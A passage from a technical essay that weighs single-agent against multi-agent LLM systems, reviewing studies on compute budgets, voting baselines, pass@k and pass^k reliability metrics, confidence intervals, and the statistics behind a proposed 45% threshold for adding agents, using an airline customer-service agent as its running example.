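$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

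Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher with $C$ than with $M$. An agent that has $C$ could write the team's messages itself and then apply the team's decision rule, so it can always do at least as well.

The argument holds only if the single agent uses its context perfectly. A real model may overlook the one line in a long record showing that a customer has no insurance. It then works in effect from a degraded context $\tilde{C}$, and the inequality doesn't determine whether $\tilde{C}$ is more or less informative than $M$. The inequality also doesn't apply if the messages contain information from outside $C$, such as a record that one worker looked up and the single agent never saw. Token budgets don't appear in the inequality, so the claim about equal budgets needs experimental evidence.

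Tran and Kiela ran those experiments with four models on two sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy for a single agent, a team that works through a plan in sequence, and a debating team.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
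| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams clearly outperform the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. Most of the sequential team's lead at that limit comes from the two Gemini models, whose token budgets were unreliable. At high limits, the single agent and the debating team perform almost equally well, but they didn't use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 10,000 on one set of questions, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens as a single agent and 4,061 as a debating team.

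They also tested the assumption about context by corrupting the reasoning Qwen3-30B had written before answering. When they replaced 30% of it with random tokens, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences, which seems closer to what happens in a long conversation, never put the team ahead. So the assumption matters, but a team helped only when the damage was severe. None of these tasks involved tools, which limits how far the results apply to the airline.

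Jwalapuram and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. They tested six frameworks that design a team automatically and compared them with a vote over five samples. The table shows the results with GPT-5. The dollar figures are for the whole test, including the cost of searching for a design.

| Test | Five-sample vote | Most accurate automatic team |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 87.4% for $46 | 87.0% for $39 |
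| Very hard mathematics | 33.9% for $116 | 38.2% for $1,288 |
| Software repairs | 57.1% for $286 | 56.0% for $227 |
| Research in a fixed set of documents | 83.9% for $67 | 81.6% for $126 |
| Synthetic problems about share trades | 57.0% for $478 | about 63% for $910 |

Their conclusion that automatic teams consistently underperform voting is too strong for these figures. Five of the six frameworks beat the vote on the mathematics problems. One of them scored 37.6% for $147, only 27% more than the vote cost, so a vote over six or seven samples would be a useful comparison. On science questions and software repairs, the best team was slightly cheaper than the vote, so under the directional rule the vote doesn't rule out a gain at equal cost. Selection also affects the accuracy figures on both sides. Choosing the best of six frameworks favors the teams, while the vote's figure is the best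 score observed across several entries. Searching for a design can also be a one-time expense, which would matter less to a company with millions of requests than on a test with a few hundred.

The systems that the automatic frameworks built are stronger evidence against them. Half of the 14 final designs from one framework ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which amounts to voting. In another framework, the GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately more than 90% of the time, so they had nothing to discuss.

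The largest gain in the study came from a team that the researchers designed by hand for the share-trading problems. One agent parsed the question, others found the relevant prices and did the calculations for each investor, and an ordinary program directed the work and compared the results. With GPT-5, the team scored 96.5% for $555, while voting scored 57.0% for $478. The 16% difference in cost is far too small to explain the gain. But the single agent didn't have the program or the researchers' breakdown of the problem. A single agent that followed the same steps with the same program might have done just as well, and the one-context baseline would test this.

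Other evidence favors multi-agent systems. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared voting, self-revision, debate and mixture-of-agents, in which a model reads several agents' answers and combines them. When each method used its most efficient settings, the multi-agent methods performed better with the same compute, and mixture-of-agents did best. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens. The models and settings differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that testing one team design at one compute budget isn't enough to judge multi-agent systems.

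### When spending more is the point

Comparing a team with a single agent at the same budget may seem to miss the reason for having a team. A single agent often stops long before it reaches its limit, as Qwen3-30B did, and raising the limit doesn't make it run longer. If spending another $10 improves the team's answer but not the single agent's, a company with an important question should use the team.

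That argument is reasonable, but the evaluator should test it by running both systems at increasing budgets until neither improves. The single agent should be allowed to spend its budget however works best, including on more samples, longer reasoning or repeated review. If its accuracy levels off below the team's, the team can make use of money that a single agent can't. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of writing code with mathematical proofs of correctness, found early signs of this. Agents working alone were very efficient at low budgets, while a multi-agent system kept improving its files over hundreds of model calls, though the evidence for this continued improvement is anecdotal. Which approach did better overall depended on the model. Dividing the problem helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or the two Claude 4.5 models.

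Speed is a stronger argument for splitting a task among agents, because voting doesn't save time. Suppose someone needs a fact about each of 60 companies, and each takes a minute to find. One agent needs an hour, while six agents that split the list need about ten minutes plus the time to combine their results. If six agents each research all 60 companies and then vote, they still need an hour, even if they all run at once.

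A single agent can often save time by making several tool calls at once. Anthropic reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, but this figure combines two changes. The lead agent started several subagents at once, which requires a multi-agent system, and each subagent used several tools at once, which a single agent can also do. The baseline was Anthropic's earlier agents, which searched one step at a time.

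To test whether a team is faster, the evaluator should give both systems the same deadlines, say two, ten and sixty minutes, and let the single agent make parallel calls and run parallel attempts. The results should include completed tasks, wrongful writes and cost in dollars at each deadline. A team might well do better on the 60 companies. It has less of an advantage when a customer wants to cancel a flight because, as Yang and Shi note, the customer supplies information turn by turn, and the agents can't divide up work they don't know about yet.

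## How many runs and which statistics does a claim need?

Even on an equal budget, a multi-agent team may beat a single agent by chance, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and a benchmark contains only a few of the requests that customers might make. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many times to run each task and how large a lead must be to count as evidence that the team is better.

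### At least once, or every time

If an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. Both are averages over tasks, and with k = 1 both equal the completion rate. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for τ-bench because a customer service agent has to be right every time. The older pass@k comes from code generation, where a program can test several attempts and keep one that works.

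Suppose an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task. The estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The formulas count the ways of choosing $k$ of the $n$ runs. With four successes in five runs, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Every set of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

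Cubing the success rate instead would give 51%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that the equivalent shortcut underestimates pass@k. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a pass^3 of 12.5%, but cubing its measured success rate over three runs gives 25% on average. The correct formulas need at least k runs of every task.

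Two agents with the same completion rate can differ greatly on both measures:

| | Agent A: 70% chance on every task | Agent B: always solves the same 70% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 97% | 70% |
| pass^3 | 34% | 70% |

One run of each task isn't enough to distinguish Agent A from Agent B, and either would fail three in ten of an airline's customers. Agent B is easier to manage because it fails the same requests each time, so the airline can identify those requests and send them to a person. Agent A is better for work like programming, where it can attempt a task several times and a test can identify the successful attempts.

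Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent had a completion rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

An average score can be stable across runs even when results on individual test cases vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 with the same setup, in which the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 in every run, 16 in only some runs and one in none.

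Large values of k make pass@k less useful for judging a product. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent has any chance of solving, however small. Pass@k can still help explain an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu found that after Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B further, its completion rate rose by 4 to 14 points across all five areas of business, but its pass@5 showed no statistically significant gain. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

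### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measure reliability more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, with twelve metrics across four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost each time | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Performance when conditions change slightly | Reworded instructions, tool failures, reformatted data |
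| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often it breaks a constraint, and how badly | A language model judged each episode |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

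Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents generally handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the project's public summary, adds that every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

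Part of this lag may come from how the researchers score consistency. If an agent's success rate on a task is $\hat p$, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. This equals 1 for an agent that always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A model that goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency falls. This metric makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it probably doesn't explain the whole lag. All 15 models are older than the GPT-6 generation. Both harnesses run a single agent, so the results don't cover teams.

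### How precise is a completion rate?

If an agent completes half of 50 tasks in one run of each, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side, from 36% to 64%. With 20 tasks, it extends about 22 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error behind these intervals next to every score. For a completion rate $p$ on $M$ tasks, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

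This treats the tasks as a random sample of everything customers might ask. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration on two of their six benchmarks because those tasks were expensive to run, so a single score from either benchmark is very imprecise.

Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between tasks in the agent's true success rate, and let $w$ be the average variance between runs of one task. With $n$ runs of each task, the variance of the completion rate is

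$$\frac{\tau^2 + w/n}{M}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The table shows the effect for 50 tasks whose true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives $\tau^2 = 1/12$ and $w = 1/6$.

| Runs of each task | Correct 95% interval | Interval if every run counts as a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 14 points | ± 14 points |
| 3 | ± 10 points | ± 8 points |
| 10 | ± 9 points | ± 4 points |
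| Unlimited | ± 8 points | ± 0 points |

Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake in the last column with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

An evaluator can avoid the mistake by resampling whole tasks, as Yang and Shi do. A program draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of each task it draws. It recalculates the completion rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The program should draw closely related tasks, such as ten variations on one refund request, as a group. In Miller's example from a reading test, ignoring such groups made the standard error three times too small.

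Even careful intervals tend to be too narrow on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods on simulated results with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and ordinary resampling also did poorly on small samples. When an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, runs from 84% to 100%. The Wilson interval assumes one run of each task. For grouped results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

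More runs are the right remedy if the goal is only to measure how well an agent does on the benchmark's own tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs on the same 500 tasks. They calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study that ran each setup 52 times on one coding task. That measures the variation between runs well, but a single task can't show which setup is better in general.

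Setting the model's output randomness to zero didn't make the runs identical. Two such runs began with the same 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

An evaluator should usually compare two systems task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. For example, if the airline's single agent and its team each attempt the same 50 tasks once, the evaluator would compare their two results on each task.

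| | Team passes | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent passes | 27 | 3 |
| Single agent fails | 8 | 12 |

The team leads 70% to 60%. If the two systems had run on separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for this 10-point lead would be about 19 points either side. The paired comparison uses the difference on each task, which is zero for the 39 tasks where both systems had the same result, so the interval narrows to 13 points either side. It still includes zero, so the team may be no better. The same pattern over 100 tasks would give an interval of 9 points either side, which would be reasonable evidence of a gain.

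The evaluator can work out the number of tasks in advance with Miller's formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ (a "power" of 80%), with a 5% risk of a false positive, a paired comparison needs

$$M = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + w_A/n + w_B/n)}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two systems' true success rates, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their variances between runs.

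Suppose both systems' success rates are spread evenly, as before, and have a correlation of 0.5. Then $\omega^2 = 1/12$. (Miller gives 1/9, apparently an arithmetic slip.) With 50 tasks and three runs of each, the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect is about 17 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 610 tasks with three runs each, or 370 with ten. Many published comparisons use far fewer tasks, so "no significant difference" often means only that the test was too small to detect one.

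### Rare errors need more data

Suppose a single agent makes a wrongful write in 2.8% of episodes, about the rate Yang and Shi observed, and the airline hopes that a team will halve it to 1.4%. Detecting that fall with 80% power requires

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(0.028 \times 0.972 + 0.014 \times 0.986)}{0.014^2} \approx 1{,}640$$

independent episodes per system. In that many episodes, the single agent would make about 46 wrongful writes and the team about 23. If the errors were ten times as common, about 130 episodes per system would be enough to detect the same halving.

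Running 50 tasks 33 times each would produce 1,650 episodes, but they wouldn't be independent, and the result would depend heavily on those 50 tasks. A better way to save money is to run only tasks in which a wrongful write is possible. If half the tasks qualify, the wrongful-write rates on them are 5.6% and 2.8%, and about 800 episodes per system are enough.

An error that never appears may still be possible. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/N$, known as the rule of three. A team with no wrongful writes in 150 episodes could still have a true rate of 2%, which is more than the 1.4% the airline hoped for. If those episodes were three runs of each of 50 tasks, the limit could be as high as 6%, depending on how similar the runs of each task are.

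The limit is even higher when few tasks can reveal the error. For example, running each of Yang and Shi's three eligible retail tasks three times gives only nine informative episodes. Even if all nine were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 28%.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Testing several teams and reporting only the best makes teams look better than they are. Suppose four team designs are all as good as the single agent. Ignoring ties, the best of the four will beat the single agent 80% of the time, because each of the five systems is equally likely to come first. With one run of 20 tasks and the even spread of difficulty used above, the best team's average lead over the single agent would be about 9 points.

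Kim and colleagues propose that teams stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of tasks. To check this rule, they compared the single agent with the best of four teams on 20 tasks at a time. Yang and Shi question this selection. The best team may have scored highest partly by luck, which makes any gain over the single agent less convincing. A loss is more convincing, because even the luckiest team didn't win. To measure a gain fairly, an evaluator can choose the best design on one set of tasks and test it on another.

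Testing many explanations causes a similar problem. If none of a regression's 20 coefficients reflects a real effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The interaction behind the 45% rule has a p-value of 0.004, which would remain significant after this correction for up to 12 tests.

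But the regression also treats 260 configurations as independent, although they come from six benchmarks. Configurations on the same benchmark are related, like repeated runs of one task. Yang and Shi note that the interaction wasn't significant after Kim and colleagues corrected for related results.

Yang and Shi's own results need the same caution. With a second simulated customer, one of their teams had a 10-point lead, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 points. This was the only significant gain for a team among many comparisons, and they did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The result also doesn't establish that changing the simulator made a difference, because the 7-point change in the team's gain has an interval from −3 to +18.

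### When a gain is compared with its own baseline

Plotting each team's gain against the single agent's score can mislead as a test of whether teams help weak agents more than strong ones, because the gain is the team's score minus that same single-agent score. If the single agent has an unlucky run, its score falls and the team's gain rises by the same amount, while a lucky run does the opposite. The plot will therefore tend to slope downwards even if teams help all agents equally.

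Yang and Shi derive the size of this effect. Let $p$ be the single agent's true completion rate and $e$ the sampling error in its measured score, $P$. The measured gain, $\Delta$, depends on the true rate through a slope $\beta$:

$$P = p + e, \qquad \Delta = g + \beta p + u - e,$$

where $g$ is a constant and $u$ is the sampling error in the team's score. If the errors are independent, then with enough data the fitted slope approaches

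$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $p$ and $e$, so $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences. If $\lambda$ is 80%, a true slope of zero appears as −0.2. A team's apparent gain would then fall by 10 points as the single agent's score rose from 30% to 80%, even though the true gain stayed the same.

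A share of 80% is realistic, since it occurs when true completion rates have a standard deviation of 14 points and each measured score comes from one run of 50 tasks. With 20 tasks, the false slope would be about −0.4. The effect is smaller if both systems run the same tasks, because they share some of the error.

The effect can also create a false threshold, below which teams appear to help and above which they appear to hurt. A fitted line passes through the average score and the average gain, so if teams make no difference on average, the line crosses zero at the single agents' average score.

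To avoid this, the evaluator can measure the single agent's ability in episodes that aren't used to calculate the gain. Yang and Shi use the same model's average score in the other two domains. Errors in that score can make a real slope look flatter, but they can't create one. In simulations with no true slope, the naive method found a significant downward slope about 20% of the time. Their method found one 7% of the time, which is still above the 2.5% target.

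Those simulations also greatly overestimated the study's power, because they included only the variation between tasks. They suggested that 18 combinations of model and domain would be enough to detect a moderate slope, but in the real data the variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what task sampling alone would produce.

### Fixing the plan in advance

An evaluator who chooses details such as the number of runs or the main measure after seeing the results can favour a preferred system, even unintentionally. Preregistration means publishing the plan before the experiment. For a comparison of agents, the plan should state the tasks, number of runs, budget, main measure, analysis and treatment of crashed episodes.

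The way crashed episodes are counted can reverse a result. In a side comparison by Yang and Shi, which used a collaborator's runs of a small model on airline tasks, 69 of the single agent's episodes had crashed. Counting them as failures put the team of agents 16 points ahead, while leaving them out put it 7 points behind. Yang and Shi kept this comparison out of their main analysis.

Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see what changed. Yang and Shi published a dated log of their changes, which shows that they relaxed one validity check after seeing the results. They report that this didn't change which results passed. They also disclose that the agent team failed another check, which tested whether the database agent carried out the orchestrator's orders exactly, and that they didn't rerun the full experiment with a fix.

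They also released every trajectory, along with the prompts, code and token records. Readers can therefore apply a different definition of a wrongful write to the same episodes, or recalculate an interval by resampling whole tasks, which they couldn't do with only a table of average scores.

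## When does adding agents raise task completion?

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams of agents the same prompts, tools and tasks. Teams raised the success rate by 81% on one benchmark, cut it by 70% on another, and made almost no difference on average. So whether extra agents help must depend on the task and the model. Kim and colleagues propose predicting this with a simple rule that teams stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks.

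### Five designs on six benchmarks

The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026. It compares a single agent with the independent, debating, orchestrated and hybrid teams described earlier, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind today's best. The study tested nine models in all five designs on four benchmarks, which makes 180 configurations. Testing eight models in the same designs on two software benchmarks added 80, for a total of 260.

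| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Orchestrator, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 31.8% | Debating, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Debating, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Orchestrator (−19.2%) |
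| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

The changes in brackets are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is 28 percentage points. The average change over all 24 combinations of benchmark and team design is −0.3%, but without Finance Agent it would be about −15%. Kim and colleagues report a range of −58.7% to +77.2% alongside the −0.3% average. This range describes how widely the 24 results vary, not how precisely they measured the average.

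The independent team came last on five of the six benchmarks. Its aggregator joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so its poor results aren't evidence against repeated sampling with a vote, which the study didn't test.

It is hard to tell how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues write in one place that they equalised the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they equalised reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Their settings allowed a single agent up to 10 iterations, but allowed three debating agents up to 27 (three rounds of three iterations each). Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, and teams took 11 to 44. With an orchestrator, success per 1,000 tokens fell by two thirds although the success rate hardly changed, which implies the team used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the budgets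 as only approximately matched.

If the teams did have more computation available, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence that adding agents hurt performance there, but the extra computation could explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

### Why teams helped with finance but not with crafting

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with two examples. In the first, from PlanCraft, the task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent does this in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team assigns the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent does necessary work, while the other two add messages that the agents have to write and read.

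The financial example is a question about a merger. A single agent searches the news, then company filings, and spends five more turns following leads one at a time, but its research is still too narrow. In the team, one agent covers news and regulation, another covers the filings, and a third assesses the effect on operations. The three work in parallel, and the orchestrator combines their findings.

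These examples suggest dividing a task only when its parts can proceed separately. That seems right, although the researchers chose both examples after seeing the results. They also score each benchmark's "complexity", but the score doesn't explain the contrast, since Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) are almost equal. The score is partly based on how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict where teams will do badly.

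In a small side experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, orchestrated teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company scored two to five points higher when the workers, rather than the orchestrator, used the strong model.

### Where the 45% rule comes from

The rule comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms matter here. If $n$ is the number of agents and $P_{\mathrm{SA}}$ the single agent's score on the same benchmark, they are

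$$\beta_4 \log(1+n) + \beta_{17}\, P_{\mathrm{SA}} \log(1+n), \qquad \beta_4 = 0.040, \quad \beta_{17} = -0.236.$$

The first term is the effect of extra agents when the single agent's score is average. The second makes that effect smaller as the score rises. Extra agents stop helping where the two cancel out:

$$P_{\mathrm{SA}}^{*} = -\frac{\beta_4}{\beta_{17}} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17.$$

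This threshold is expressed in standard deviations above the average single-agent score, which Kim and colleagues convert to a completion rate of about 45%. By that measure, an airline should consider a team of agents if its single agent completes 30% of requests, but not if it completes 70%.

The calculation gives only a rough estimate of the break-even point. The 95% interval for $\beta_4$ runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if $\beta_{17}$ were known exactly, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it. That average is about 45%. If teams made no difference, comparing a gain with its own baseline would still produce a threshold there as a statistical artifact.

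There is a good reason to expect some threshold, but not the same one everywhere. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers agents that debate in rounds. Suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents is right, another round changes that share by

$$(1-p)a - pb,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. If debate corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps until the agents are 80% accurate. If it corrects 10% and spoils 15%, it already hurts above 40%. This model is simple, because in reality $a$ and $b$ depend on how many of the other agents are right. But it shows why the threshold should move with the task and with how good the agents are at recognising a correct argument.

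### How well the rule holds up

The coefficient behind the rule, $\beta_{17}$, loses statistical significance under both of the study's stricter checks. Its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues accounted for related configurations, and to 0.084 when they instead corrected for testing 19 coefficients.

The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the threshold as confirmed by both checks. The coefficient that passed both is a different one, for the single agent's score on its own. It is positive, which means systems in general do better where the single agent does well. This is unsurprising and doesn't help anyone decide whether to add agents.

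They also checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%). Each pair had only 20 tasks, and the regression also uses these results, so they aren't a fully independent test of the rule. They also support one half of the rule more than the other.

| Single agent's score | Pairs | Best team did better | Expected if all five systems were equally good |
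|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 9 | About 7 |
| 45% or above | 7 | 1 | Between 5 and 6 |

The last column applies the 80% chance that the best of four teams beats the single agent by luck alone. Nine wins out of nine is therefore only slightly better than chance, and three of those wins amounted to one extra task. The results for the seven strong single agents are more persuasive, because in six cases even the best team scored 5 to 15 points lower. Some of those agents may have had a lucky run, but the evidence against adding agents to a strong single agent is still better than the evidence for adding them to a weak one.

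Newer models followed the same broad pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent and 48% with its best team, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 34% and 48%. The two Gemini gains, of 14 points each on 100 tasks, are large enough to take seriously. The regression predicted that the hybrid would be the best team for all three models, but the hybrid wasn't the best for any of them.

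That result is disappointing compared with the study's claim to pick the best design in 87% of held-out configurations, a figure that came from benchmarks the regression had already seen. The coordination measures also add little. A regression with only ability, tools and number of agents explains 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, while the full regression, with five times as many parameters, explains 37.3%.

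In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". It is a useful reason to test a team before paying for one, but it shouldn't replace the test. None of the six benchmarks included a customer, real or simulated. Yang and Shi have since tried the rule on agents that serve simulated users.

### What "17.2 times" measures

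The study's best-known numbers may be its "error amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues define the factor as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in each run's record. A factor of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes.

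They define a second factor, the team's task failure rate divided by the single agent's. The table shows this factor, calculated from their pooled success rates.

| Design | Success rate | Failed tasks relative to single agent | Trace-token factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debating peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
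| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The pooled rates seem to average only the first four benchmarks, and including the other two gives factors of about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for the orchestrated team. By any of these figures, independent agents fail somewhat more tasks than a single agent, and an orchestrated team fails about as many. A factor of 17.2 couldn't apply to failed tasks, because a single agent already fails more than half of the tasks.

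The trace-token factor can at most support a claim about wasted work, and it's a strange measure even of that. Independent agents have the highest factor for coordination failures, but their coordination-failure rate is zero in the same study's separate classification of errors, because they never coordinate. Debating peers have the second-highest factor and the best success rate. The 17.2 figure is therefore the wrong number to cite as the risk of leaving out an orchestrator.

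The published abstract highlights a related result, that error amplification matters more when the single agent's score is high. This result was still statistically significant when the researchers accounted for related configurations (p = 0.030), but not when they corrected for multiple tests. Each design has the same error amplification factor on every benchmark, so the regression can't separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between the five designs.

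Kim and colleagues also report that an orchestrator reduces some kinds of error. Logical contradictions, where an agent asserts something and its opposite, appeared in 9.1% of cases with an orchestrator, which they describe as a 36.4% reduction. Context omissions, where an agent ignores something established earlier, appeared in 8.3%, which they describe as a 66.8% reduction. But they give the baselines as ranges, 12.3% to 18.7% for contradictions and 15.8% to 25.2% for omissions, so the reduction could be anywhere from 26% to 51% for contradictions and from 47% to 67% for omissions.

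Even the low ends would be worthwhile improvements in the agents' reasoning, but the orchestrated team's overall success rate was no higher than the single agent's. The errors the team removed may have been harmless, or its extra messages may have introduced others. The figures also don't count wrongful writes or hallucinated actions.

### Stronger models leave less for a team to fix

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to repeat comparisons that the designers of three team frameworks had published with earlier models.

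| Test | Earlier models: single → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash: single → team | Share of failures the team removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63%, then 31% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33%, then 6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35%, then 13% |

Gao and colleagues print the first gain as 10.7%, but it is 20.7 points. An agent that already scores 90% can't gain 20 points, so gains must shrink somewhat as scores rise. The last column therefore shows the share of remaining failures that teams removed, which was still much smaller with the newer model.

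None of these three tests involves changing an environment. The teams also wrote 3.5 to 13 times as much text as the single agents, so a vote among several single attempts might have matched even the small gains that remained. The exception in the study was AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, where teams still did consistently better while writing 11 times as much text. This result is consistent with the idea that a team needs failures it can fix, but also with the idea that hard problems benefit from more computation.

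Gao and colleagues suggest having a single agent handle some requests and a team handle others, and they report accuracy gains of 1.1% to 12% from such combinations. An airline could similarly send only its hardest requests to a team, provided it can recognise them before an agent cancels a flight.

### What fits in a handoff

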